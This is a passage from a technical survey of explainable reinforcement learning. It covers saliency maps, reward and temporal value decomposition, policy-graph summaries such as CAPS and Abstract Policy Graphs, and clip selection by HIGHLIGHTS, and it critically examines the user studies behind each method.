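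Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, and it challenges people's interpretations of the maps more than the maps themselves. For example, an agent may well respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left. In that case, the map of the original frame would be accurate, and only the general claim about tunnels would be false.

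Later work tried to measure whether the maps are accurate. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. One test started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered the most salient pixels first, about 1.2% of the frame at a time. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. Another test scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, which should change the map. Scrambling the output layer changed the map less with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues than with a similar method that covers up regions. Huber and colleagues propose a fix.

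Huber and colleagues also separate the two parts of a Q-value, the value of the state and the advantage of the action. The Q-value of "stop" at the doorway is high partly because the robot is near its destination, which is true whether it stops or drives on. To find the inputs that favour one action, an analyst should use the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which removes the value of the state. The methods performed quite differently depending on which quantity they measured, so a saliency map should be labelled with the quantity it explains.

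*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to measure how an agent's attention patterns change during training. This approach relies less on one person's reading of one picture, but a trend in saliency needs the same kind of intervention before it supports a claim about causes. The accuracy tests have problems too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, still lists the size of the altered regions and what replaces them among the decisions that affect their results.

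### Splitting the value by type of reward

Even an accurate saliency map gives no reason why the action is worth taking. Reward decomposition supplies one by splitting the reward into types, such as deliveries, time and collisions. If the reward at each step is the sum of its types, the value of an action is too:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ is the expected total of rewards of type *i*. This works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The robot's two options in front of a person split like this:

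| Type of reward | Drive on | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Time | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Collision | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | −3.6 | 7.0 |

The totals alone would not show that waiting loses 1.4 more points to time but avoids an expected loss of 10 points from collisions and makes the delivery certain.

The agent learns each component Qᵢ by updating it after every step with the reward of that type. The updates must all use the same next action. If the time component were updated as if the robot would hurry and the collision component as if it would wait, their sum would not be the value of any one policy. Milani and colleagues note that the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning, so the method can't simply be added to a trained agent.

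*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested these explanations on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which object it would attack at each of 14 decision points. After each prediction, one group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for six types of reward, another saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005).

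Participants' accuracy in predicting single actions, however, varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over time. At three of the 14 points, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some of the people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while the control group used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". At another point, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted wrongly, because the agent's own health was decisive there and the bars did not show how much it mattered.

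The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. Its expected losses from damaging friendly units were large even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend when it had an alternative. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. The training algorithm caused the flaw by estimating values for an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. After training, the random actions stopped but the estimates stayed the same, so the bars showed the network's estimates accurately but were misleading about what the agent would do.

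Follow-up studies asked people to judge which types of reward an agent prefers. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward decomposition improved these judgements in both environments, and adding it to example clips was no better than using it alone. But samples in this field are small. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) pairs reward decomposition with a depiction of where another action would have led. Its larger study had 27 to 31 people per condition, a sample the paper describes as in line with earlier ones. With groups of that size, finding no difference between two explanations is weak evidence that they are equally good.

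### Splitting the value by time step

Suppose a robot can choose between two errands. Errand A pays 10 points at once. Errand B pays 5 points at once and 5 more four steps later. Without discounting, both are worth 10, and if the points are all of one type, reward decomposition gives identical bars for them as well. Listing the expected reward at each step separates them:

| Steps after the choice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
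|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errand A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Errand B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two errands are equally good by the policy's objective, but a technician who plans to switch the robot off after three steps has a reason to prefer one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of B would fall to 5 + 0.9⁴ × 5 ≈ 8.3, and the list would show that the delay accounts for the whole difference.

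Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, produce such lists for a trained policy. They define O_h(s, a) as the expected outcome *h* steps after the agent takes *a* in *s* and then follows its policy. The outcome can be a reward or an event such as "picks up the passenger", in which case O_h is the event's probability at that step. When the outcome is the reward,

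Q(s, a) = Σ γ^h O_h(s, a).

An analyst could estimate O_h by averaging over recorded runs, but a trained agent rarely takes the actions that it considers inferior, so the recordings contain little about the alternatives. Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn running totals. Let G_n(s, a) be the expected total over *n* steps, with G_0 = 0. After a step from *s* to *s′* with outcome *o*, the correction is

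G_n(s, a) ← G_n(s, a) + α (o + γ G_{n−1}(s′, a′) − G_n(s, a)),

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in *s′*. The rule needs only single steps, and these can come from an agent that explores at random. Subtracting neighbouring totals then gives the outcome at each step:

O_h = (G_{h+1} − G_h) / γ^h.

For errand B without discounting, the totals are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, and the differences between successive totals give its row in the table. Each total depends only on the one for a shorter horizon. Ruggeri and colleagues use this to prove that estimates stored in a table converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

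The list has to end after some number of steps, *H*. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the part of the value beyond *H* steps is at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With 30 steps and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.4 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it can be 74 out of a possible 100, so a 30-step explanation could leave out most of the value behind the decision.

They tested the method on a taxi in a small grid world. The taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the explanation gave a high probability of picking up the passenger after four or five steps and delivering them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it gave a high probability of refuelling first, and the pickup moved to step 18 or later. Comparing the two explanations shows the fuel level at which the policy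 switches to refuelling first.

Such a list gives a separate probability for each step but does not show how the steps depend on each other. If refuelling has a probability of 0.5 at step 4 and at step 6, the taxi may always refuel exactly once, or it may refuel twice on half of its trips and never on the others. Similarly, an expected reward of 5 may mean a certain reward of 5 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting the full distribution of outcomes as future work.

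To check accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues computed the true probabilities from the known rules of the grid world and compared them with the estimates in every state that the taxi reached in 10,000 episodes. For the actions that the policy chose, the mean squared error ranged from 0.000004 to 0.0005 depending on the event, so even for the worst event the typical error was about 0.02. The largest single errors were much bigger, averaging between 0.12 and 0.28 over ten training runs for chosen actions and up to 0.78 for actions that the policy did not choose. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable and trustworthy. That description fits the average errors, but it fits less well for comparisons with rejected actions, which a user needs to learn why the taxi didn't do something else. Many of the true probabilities are probably close to zero, which would make a small average error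 easier to achieve.

The taxi's policy came from a table, but *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) applies the same idea to deep agents that play Atari games. Towers retrains a finished agent to output the expected reward for each of the next N steps (40 in his examples), then uses a large language model to summarise the list for people without technical knowledge. In a survey, 100 people had to identify an unknown agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. His explanations of the future were significantly more effective than two baselines, but they included videos of similar past decisions as well as the reward summaries, so the result can't be attributed to the summaries alone.

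### Recording expected outcomes during training

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) instead split the value by the states the agent will visit. They try to identify the future that the Q-values were based on when the agent learned them, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues estimate what will happen when the finished policy runs.

Their method keeps a second table, H, next to the table of Q-values. For each state and action, H(s, a) is a map of expected future visits to every pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning corrects Q(s, a), the method corrects the map from the same experience:

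H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, m) − H(s, a)).

Here 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 at the current pair and 0 elsewhere, and *m* is the action with the highest Q-value in *s′*. This is the Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action, multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a) after every correction. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that each correction preserves it.

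In a blackjack example, the record helped explain why one agent became too cautious. The agent had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and its record contained an inflated chance of going over 21 after drawing another card. Simulating the finished agent with fresh cards could not have revealed this error, because fresh cards follow the true odds. Yau and colleagues call the record a "belief map" and its contents the agent's "intention", but the record is a weighted count of visits and does not require the agent to have goals or beliefs.

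The method needs a lot of memory, because it stores a map of all the state-action pairs for each pair. A taxi problem with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 Q-values and nine million map entries. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few concepts that people recognise, but then someone must again decide how to group states. With deep networks, the guarantee also no longer holds, since a separate network has to learn the map and neither network starts at zero. An engineer can still check whether the visits multiplied by their rewards add up to the Q-value. This check can reveal errors, but passing it doesn't prove that the map is right, because many different maps give the same total.

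### Can anyone recover these outcomes afterwards?

Yau and colleagues also claim to prove that no post-hoc method, meaning one that starts from a finished agent, can produce explanations of this kind. Their theorem covers problems with more than one optimal policy. In the example behind it, an agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to another choice between an ending with a reward of 2 and one with a reward of 1. The value of the starting state is 2 whichever branch the agent takes, so nobody can tell from that value which branch it will take.

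This is correct about the value of one state, but an engineer with a finished agent usually has more information. The Q-values show that the two branches tie. With a simulator and the agent's tie-breaking rule, the engineer can run the agent and watch what it does. Once the first action is fixed, the example is unambiguous because the better ending then has the higher Q-value. So the theorem rules out methods that use only values, but not methods that also use the policy and the environment.

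A more general argument supports Yau and colleagues and doesn't depend on tied policies. A Q-value is one number, while the corresponding map has many entries, so different futures can have the same Q-value. The 7 points for waiting at the doorway could stand for a guaranteed delivery after 30 steps, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7, or for a delivery after 20 steps with a 1 in 58 chance of a collision, which is worth (57/58) × 8 − (1/58) × 50 = 7.

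A simulation also can't show which of them shaped the Q-value during training if the training data differed from the simulator. In the blackjack example, the distorted odds existed only in the recorded hands. Different training histories can produce the same Q-values, so telling them apart requires those hands or a record made during training. Temporal Policy Decomposition works on finished policies without contradicting the theorem, because it gathers new experience and predicts what will happen next. An engineer deciding whether to let the robot through the door needs that prediction, but finding out why the robot became so cautious requires the training record.

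### Decisions that only make sense together

None of these methods reveals whether a decision depends on a later one. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that leaves the direct path to pick up a key, which opens a door to a shortcut. If someone blocks the door, fetching the key is a waste of time. They measure the dependence by forbidding the later decision, planning again, and checking how much less likely the earlier decision becomes:

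link score = π(a | s) − π′(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the original policy takes *a* in *s*, and π′ is the policy that the same planner produces when the later decision is forbidden. A score of 1 means the agent acts only for the sake of the later decision, and 0 means it would act the same way even if it could not make that decision.

The same policy can have different links between its actions, depending on the rewards. Suppose an agent makes two moves. In the first state, action A leaves it where it is, while B takes it to a second state. A always gives a reward of 1. Under one set of rewards, B gives 0.5 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. Under another, B always gives 1.5. The best policy under either set is to choose B in both states, for a total of 3. If B is forbidden in the second state, the first set gives 1.5 for starting with B and 2 for staying with A,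 so the agent switches to A and the score is 1. The second set gives 2.5 for starting with B and 2 for staying with A, so the agent still starts with B and the score is 0. A list of expected rewards would hint at the link in the first case by showing 0.5 followed by 2.5, but it wouldn't show what the agent would do without the later reward.

In the maze, the scores linked the two moves towards the key with the move through the door. When two keys opened separate shortcuts, each was linked only to its own door. When one shortcut needed both keys, the keys were linked to each other. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also simulated a person who follows only some of a system's recommendations, in 100 randomly generated problems. Choosing freely among the recommendations could leave the person worse off than before. Grouping linked recommendations avoided this and still allowed small improvements.

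A further experiment measured links by intervention alone, in a simulator where many drivers choose between an arterial road and a highway. The experimenters closed the arterial road past its tenth junction. Drivers would have done best to leave it at the first junction, but most of the change came at the ninth, where the share who stayed on the road fell by 25 percentage points. The score thus let the experimenters estimate, without access to any driver's rules, how far ahead the traffic as a whole reacts.

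Computing the score requires a new policy for every forbidden decision. That is easy in a small maze, but a deep agent may have to be retrained each time. The score then describes what training would produce under the new constraint, whereas the existing network, with its weights fixed, might still fetch the key after the door was blocked. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also point out that the score can miss links when there are alternatives. If a key opens two equally good doors, forbidding the agent to use just one of them leaves the key worth fetching, so both scores are zero.

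### From many decisions to a claim about the policy

Averaging the explanations of a few thousand individual decisions can hide the reasons for them if each explanation covers only the chosen action. When the robot waits at a doorway to avoid a collision, the reward bars for waiting show zero expected loss from collisions. The average over all such decisions would therefore suggest that collisions play no part in the robot's behaviour, even though they are the main reason it stops. That reason appears only when waiting is compared with the rejected action.

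The effects of decisions also can't simply be added when the decisions depend on each other. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by fetching a key but saves 10 by taking the shortcut behind the door it opens, for a net gain of 8. Skipping only the key loses that 8 because the door stays shut, while skipping only the door loses 10 because the agent has fetched the key for nothing. Adding these two local explanations gives an expected loss of 18 points for a policy that skips both, but the actual loss is 8. Q-values estimate the return from each action at one moment if the agent then follows its usual policy, so they can't be used to predict the effect of changing the policy in many states at once.

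Explanations of single decisions can also add up to a false claim about which inputs a policy uses. Suppose a robot has two person detectors and stops when either registers someone. When both see a person, blanking out one changes nothing, because the other still works. Each detector therefore gets a saliency of zero in every such state, and together these explanations would suggest that the robot ignores its person detectors. More explanations of the same kind would repeat the error. To find it, an engineer has to start from the claim about the policy and look for a test that could refute it, in this case blanking out both detectors at once.

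## Policy maps whose level of detail can be set

An engineer can examine a policy as a whole by drawing a policy map. Each node in the map is a group of states, and each arrow gives the probability that the policy takes the agent from one group to another. Merging nodes makes the map coarser and splitting them makes it finer, so one policy can have maps at several levels of detail. The methods for drawing these maps differ mainly in how they group states.

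### Splitting groups by their effect on value

Topin and Veloso (2019) call their maps Abstract Policy Graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm needs a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, an estimate of each state's value, and recorded transitions, which can come from training. The features that describe a state must be yes-or-no, so an engineer would first have to convert a distance reading into a feature such as "a person is within two metres". The policy can still use the original readings.

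The algorithm begins by discarding every transition in which the finished policy would now act differently, and sorts the rest by action. The delivery robot's transitions would form three groups, "drive on", "turn" and "stop". In each group *c*, the algorithm then calculates how important each feature *f* is for the value:

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁).

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel in half of the "drive on" states, and these are worth 8 points on average while the others are worth 4. The importance of carrying a parcel is then (4 − 8) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −2. The negative sign means that states with the feature are worth more on average, but the algorithm ignores the sign when deciding where to split.

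The algorithm finds the feature with the largest importance in any group, splits that group on that feature, and recalculates the importances in both new groups. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold, ε. Then it counts transitions. If 30 of the 100 transitions that start in group A end in group B, the arrow from A to B gets a probability of 0.3. Transitions that finish the run lead to an end node.

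The threshold ε sets the level of detail. Lowering ε continues the same sequence of splits, so each finer map subdivides the groups of the coarser one. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions.

The worst-case running time grows in proportion to |F|² · n, where |F| is the number of features and *n* is the number of transitions. Calculating every feature's importance takes |F| operations per transition, and a transition can pass through at most |F| splits because a feature is constant within a group once the algorithm has split on it.

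The splits also provide local explanations. The relevant features of a state are those the algorithm split on to form that state's group. Topin and Veloso interpret the remaining features as ones the agent ignores in that state.

The method was tested on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task in which the agent has to make a final item and many items require others as ingredients. The state is a list of the items the agent has, and the agent loses one point at each step until it has made the final item. One map has a node for all states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the action there is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item 1, so a person could check the node against the recipe.

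In problems with 15 items, Topin and Veloso built maps from a sample of the states and checked whether the maps correctly identified the relevant features. Over 93% of the classifications were correct with 10% of the states, and 98.7% were correct with 80% of the states. The maps also predicted the agent's later actions with consistent accuracy when the task had no randomness, but randomness made predictions steadily less accurate the further ahead they went, because the arrows average over the states in a group.

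The maps also stayed small. As the problems grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. But each map used transitions from half of all unfinished states, which comes to about 268 million in the largest problem. Even a running time that is linear in the number of transitions can still be long with that many. The policies came from value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the known rules of a task, so these results don't show how well the method works on a deep network.

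### States with the same value but different routes

Suppose the robot is approaching a junction, carrying a parcel for either the east wing or the west wing, each 30 steps away. In both cases it drives on and the state is worth 7 points, so the destination has an importance of zero and the algorithm puts the two states in the same group. At the junction, the robot turns left for the east wing and right for the west wing. If half the parcels go to each wing, the map shows a node "drive on" with an arrow of 0.5 to each of the nodes "turn left" and "turn right".

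A reader could easily conclude that the robot turns at random, although its destination fully determines which way it turns. The local explanation makes this worse by omitting the destination from the relevant features. Changing the destination wouldn't alter the robot's present action, but it would alter its route.

Topin and Veloso's own definition of a good group would put these states in different groups. It requires the policy's expected actions to be about the same at every later step, whichever state in the group the agent starts from. They use value as a substitute because comparing all future actions often takes a lot of computation. The algorithm accepts other measures, so an engineer who cares about routes could replace value with, for example, the chance that the robot enters the east wing.

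Comparing average values can also miss a feature that affects the value. Suppose the robot needs a lift, and driving on is worth 8 points if the lift is on the robot's floor and 4 if it is not. There are two floors, and all four combinations of robot and lift position are equally common. The average value is 6 for each robot floor and 6 for each lift position, so both features have an importance of zero. The algorithm therefore doesn't split the group, even though the two features together change the value by 4 points. Topin and Veloso suspect that the errors in their feature test come from choosing splits greedily, one feature at a time.

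The map can also miss rare features. If the battery is low in 2% of the "drive on" states and this lowers their average value from 8 to 4, the importance is 4 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.56. With a threshold of 1, the map would not distinguish a low battery from a full one. An engineer who wants the map to cover rare situations has to record more of them or lower the threshold for the whole map.

### CAPS and the height of a tree

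*CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) produces maps designed for people without technical training. It needs fewer than 500 recorded time steps and also works for policies that choose their actions partly at random. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends the method.

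CAPS groups the recorded steps with a clustering algorithm called CLTree, which scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The tree separates out the regions where recorded points are dense, and these regions become the groups. Cutting the tree higher up merges neighbouring groups, so the user sets the level of detail by choosing where to cut. The clustering uses each step's action and value as well as its state, but states in the same group can still have different actions. A node in the policy map can therefore have several actions, each with a probability.

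A user who doesn't want to choose a height can leave the choice to a score. CAPS picks the height *l* that minimises

value error + action entropy + λ · (number of groups).

The value error is the average squared difference between a group's mean value and the value that the map's arrows imply for it. The action entropy measures how mixed the actions within a group are, and is zero if the policy takes the same action throughout. The parameter λ is the penalty for each additional node. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

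| Groups | Value error | Action entropy | Total with λ = 0.05 | Total with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The score selects eight groups with the higher penalty and 20 with the lower one, so someone still has to choose the level of detail, now by setting λ. The result also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies the value error by 100, so the score favours a finer map.

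To get the value error, Liu and colleagues calculate the implied value from the values of the next groups, discounted by one step, but leave out the reward earned on the way. In a task where the agent loses a point at every step, even a perfect map would therefore have a value error of about 1.

CAPS labels the nodes using predicates, short statements that the user supplies, such as "moving left slowly". The user also needs a test for whether each predicate is true of a state. CAPS keeps a predicate for a node if it holds in more than a set share of the node's states. It joins predicates with "or" if they exclude each other or are only weakly correlated, and with "and" if they are strongly correlated. One label for a pole-balancing task begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right".

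An older method by Hayes and Shah keeps only what is true of every state, and it produced no label for that node. The drawback of the more tolerant rule is that a label can be false for some of a node's states. If the required share is 70% and the doorway is clear in 80% of a node's states, the label will be "the doorway is clear", even though this is false in the other 20%.

CAPS also marks as critical the 10% of nodes in which the policy is most certain of its action. Users can ask what would happen if the agent took another action there. The method then forces that action, lets the policy continue, and reports the number of steps to the end and the chance of failure. The failure estimates come from a separate neural network trained on around 100,000 samples, so this part needs far more data than the map.

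### How well the maps match the agents

Liu and colleagues compared the fidelity of CAPS with that of Abstract Policy Graphs and of a method by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor that clusters states by hand-designed features. They measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments, averaging over ten maps per method. They describe CAPS as better than or comparable to the other two in Blackjack, Gridworld, Taxi and Mountain Car. Abstract Policy Graphs did better in Cliffworld. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a policy so predictable that Abstract Policy Graphs could memorise which action belongs to which state. CAPS had similar fidelity for agents trained with two different algorithms.

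Such scores are based on single actions, and a surrogate can score well without matching the agent's total reward. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted simple surrogates to agents in several games, including a spacecraft-landing game. For one of the landing agents, a decision tree matched 78.0% of the actions but earned only 45.6% of the agent's total reward. A logistic regression, which chooses between actions by comparing weighted sums of the features, matched 73.0% of the actions and earned 198.4% of the agent's total reward.

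Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. This is sensible for replacing the agent with something simpler, but a surrogate that earns twice the agent's reward is also a poor explanation of the agent, because it evidently behaves differently over a whole run.

### What people learned from CAPS

In the first user study, 163 online workers looked at a frame from Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum between two slopes to reach the top of one of them. Most of the workers also had one of three maps. They had to find the node that matched the frame and then, after the experimenters revealed the correct node, predict the agent's next action.

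| Map | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

McCalmon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report in their abstracts 80% correct with CAPS and 10% with the next best method. In the detailed results of the 2023 paper, the figures for getting both answers right are 70% and 16%. CAPS has a large and statistically significant advantage on either set of figures.

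The source of the advantage is less clear, because neither of the competing maps had text labels and the study's results therefore don't separate the benefit of the labels from that of the grouping. Abstract Policy Graphs are at a particular disadvantage when someone has to find a node. The algorithm sorts states by action before using any features, so a group that it never splits further has no description except "states in which the agent takes this action".

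The 3% without a map is also unusual, because random guessing among Mountain Car's three actions would give about 33%. The frames evidently misled people, perhaps because the car sometimes has to move away from its goal. The 28% for Abstract Policy Graphs is close to chance.

The second study measured confidence. Students rated how well they understood an agent, studied its CAPS map, asked up to three "what if" questions and then rated their understanding again. Liu and colleagues state in the abstract that 68.2% became more confident, but their detailed counts are lower, with 15 of 51 people (29.4%) in Gridworld and 21 of 44 (47.7%) in Mountain Car. Ten people in Gridworld and eight in Mountain Car became less confident. No comparison group saw the map without asking questions, so the study doesn't show what the questions contributed.

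Participants' confidence also did not reliably indicate their accuracy. Of the 31 people who started at the highest of four confidence levels in Gridworld, only 54.8% correctly stated how many steps the agent would take, compared with all nine who started at the second-lowest level. Liu and colleagues think the confident participants relied on what they believed they knew and paid less attention to the map.

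### Training an agent to fit its map

*ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, proposes changing the agent so that a map fits it better. The first abstraction comes before training. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of training as dividing a continuous state space into a finite number of units and training the network on them. The second abstraction, after training, clusters the units so that all states in a cluster have the same action.

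*ATA* reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, with competitive rewards. In its user study, people's predictions were 35.7% more accurate on average.

The size of the units can affect how well the agent learns. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), an earlier paper on abstraction-based training, compared fine, intermediate and coarse units. Size made almost no difference to the reward when the task was to swing up and balance a pendulum, but agents with finer units performed better in Mountain Car and in balancing a pole on a cart. On some tasks, a designer who wants a small map may therefore have to accept a worse agent.

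A map made this way describes the agent that learned on the units. Suppose an engineer wants to understand the robot that stops at gaps of 65 centimetres but drives through gaps of 90. She trains a new robot on units, one of which covers all gaps from 60 to 95 centimetres. The new robot has to treat all these gaps alike, and its map can be perfectly accurate. If the new robot goes into service, the map explains the robot that people will meet. But if the old robot stays in service, the map is wrong about one of the two gaps and leaves out the behaviour that the engineer wanted to understand.

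Competitive rewards don't show that the two robots behave alike, so the engineer would need to compare their actions in the same states. If the map matches the new robot in 99% of those states and the new robot matches the old one in 90%, the map's fidelity to the old robot is between 89% and 91%. Even if the map matched the new robot in every state, its fidelity to the old one would be only 90%.

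### Condensing time

Maps can also leave out detail in time. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) condensed the play of four tanks in the strategy game StarCraft. In the harder of two scenarios, the tanks had to defeat enemy units and reach a target via eight strategic points.

A memory model stores the tanks' actions with their times and merges similar events. An "abstraction factor" determines how the model generalises these events over time intervals. The method then keeps the significant events and removes repeated ones. With a factor of 60, it condensed a winning episode of 254 steps into 60 intervals of about four steps each. The published table has 26 entries, the longest of which covers 42 steps. It shows the tanks moving for the first 56 steps and then attacking the four enemies one after another within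 20 steps.

The entries combine the actions of two or more tanks, so the table doesn't show which tank did what. The intervals also have a fixed length, regardless of what happens in them. A decisive action that lasts one step may disappear among the other three steps of its interval, while a long, uneventful drive takes up several entries.

Wai and colleagues asked people to watch games with and without explanations and to rate the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. They report 86.67% agreement for the simpler scenario and 83.33% for the harder one. These percentages measure how far people agreed in rating the explanations highly. They can't be compared with the 70% for CAPS because nobody had to predict an action or state the tanks' strategy.

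### Summarising a team without a central controller

The agents in a decentralised team each follow their own policy, see only their own surroundings and share no clock. Drawing one map per agent leaves the reader to work out how they cooperate, and the maps can mislead even if each is accurate. Suppose that on 40% of days robot 1 goes to the lobby and robot 2 goes to the mail room. On the other 60%, robot 2 goes to the lobby and robot 1 goes to the archive or the workshop, half the time each. The lobby is then each robot's most likely destination, although they never go there together.

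Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the team in a single diagram of tasks. Each node shows a task and the agents that completed it, and each arrow shows that one task came before another. Their algorithm goes through the agents one at a time. For each task on an agent's list, it adds the agent to the task's node, creating the node if necessary, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. Finally, it deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

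Suppose robot 1 clears a corridor and robot 2 fetches a trolley. They then move a cabinet together, and afterwards robot 2 delivers a parcel. The diagram has arrows from "clear corridor" and "fetch trolley" to "move cabinet", and from "move cabinet" to "deliver parcel". No path connects "clear corridor" with "fetch trolley", because the robots' separate records don't show which came first. But robot 1 must have cleared the corridor before robot 2 delivered the parcel, because the joint task came between them.

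Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves the order of each agent's tasks and that each agent's full task list appears along some path. The proof covers only the records of a single episode, so it doesn't guarantee that the team will act the same way next time.

This limit affects the size comparison by Boggess and colleagues. In a search-and-rescue problem with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had eight nodes, while separate maps in the style of CAPS had 534 in total. However, each diagram covers one episode, whereas the separate maps cover all the task sequences seen in 100 episodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative, but those 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others. They note that the diagrams fall into only six types by number of arrows, though diagrams with the same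 number of arrows can still assign the tasks to different agents.

In a user study, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to precede another. They answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with diagrams of the three most frequent plans and their probabilities, compared with 3.1 with the separate maps, a statistically significant difference. Of seven quality ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the diagrams.

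### Do maps at different levels agree?

None of these studies tested whether maps of the same policy at different levels of detail agree, or whether a reader of a coarse map would reach conclusions that a finer map contradicts. Liu and colleagues came closest. They showed maps of one policy at tree heights of 4 and 5, plotted how the errors fall as the maps grow, and compared how well people use maps of different sizes. Wai and colleagues tried several abstraction factors to find the best one for each scenario.

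If each coarse group is a union of fine groups and both maps use the same recorded steps, the coarse arrows are weighted averages of the fine arrows. The two maps' predictions of the next group then automatically agree on average, but their predictions further ahead may still differ, as the long waits at the doorway showed.

The labels can also conflict. With a required share of 70%, CAPS would label the merged node "the doorway is clear", while the finer map has a separate node labelled "the doorway is occupied". The critical nodes can also change, because CAPS always marks a tenth of the nodes as critical. A state may belong to a critical node at one height and an ordinary one at the next, although the policy hasn't changed.

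An engineer could test for such conflicts by choosing some starting states and using each map to predict what the agent will do one, five and 20 steps later. Translating the finer predictions into the coarser map's terms makes the two comparable. The engineer should then check both against new runs of the agent, because two maps built from the same 500 steps miss the same things. If no doorway was blocked during those steps, the maps could agree about what the agent does at a blocked doorway and both be wrong.

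## Explaining a policy through example clips, words and answers

The arrows in a policy map are averages over recorded steps, so they don't show the robot's individual actions. Another way to explain a policy is to play some of the recordings. A clip shows actions the agent really took, whereas a label such as "the doorway is clear" can be false for part of its node. The choice of clips can still mislead people, because they will watch a few minutes out of many hours and generalise from them.

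### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Most randomly chosen clips of a delivery robot would show it driving along empty corridors. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, looks instead for moments when a wrong action would be costly. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, give its formula for the importance of a state:

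I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions available in *s*. With invented values, three states might compare like this:

| State | Drive on | Stop | Turn | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Person in the doorway | −3.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Top of a staircase | −50.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 56.0 |

If there is room for two clips, the algorithm keeps the staircase and the doorway.

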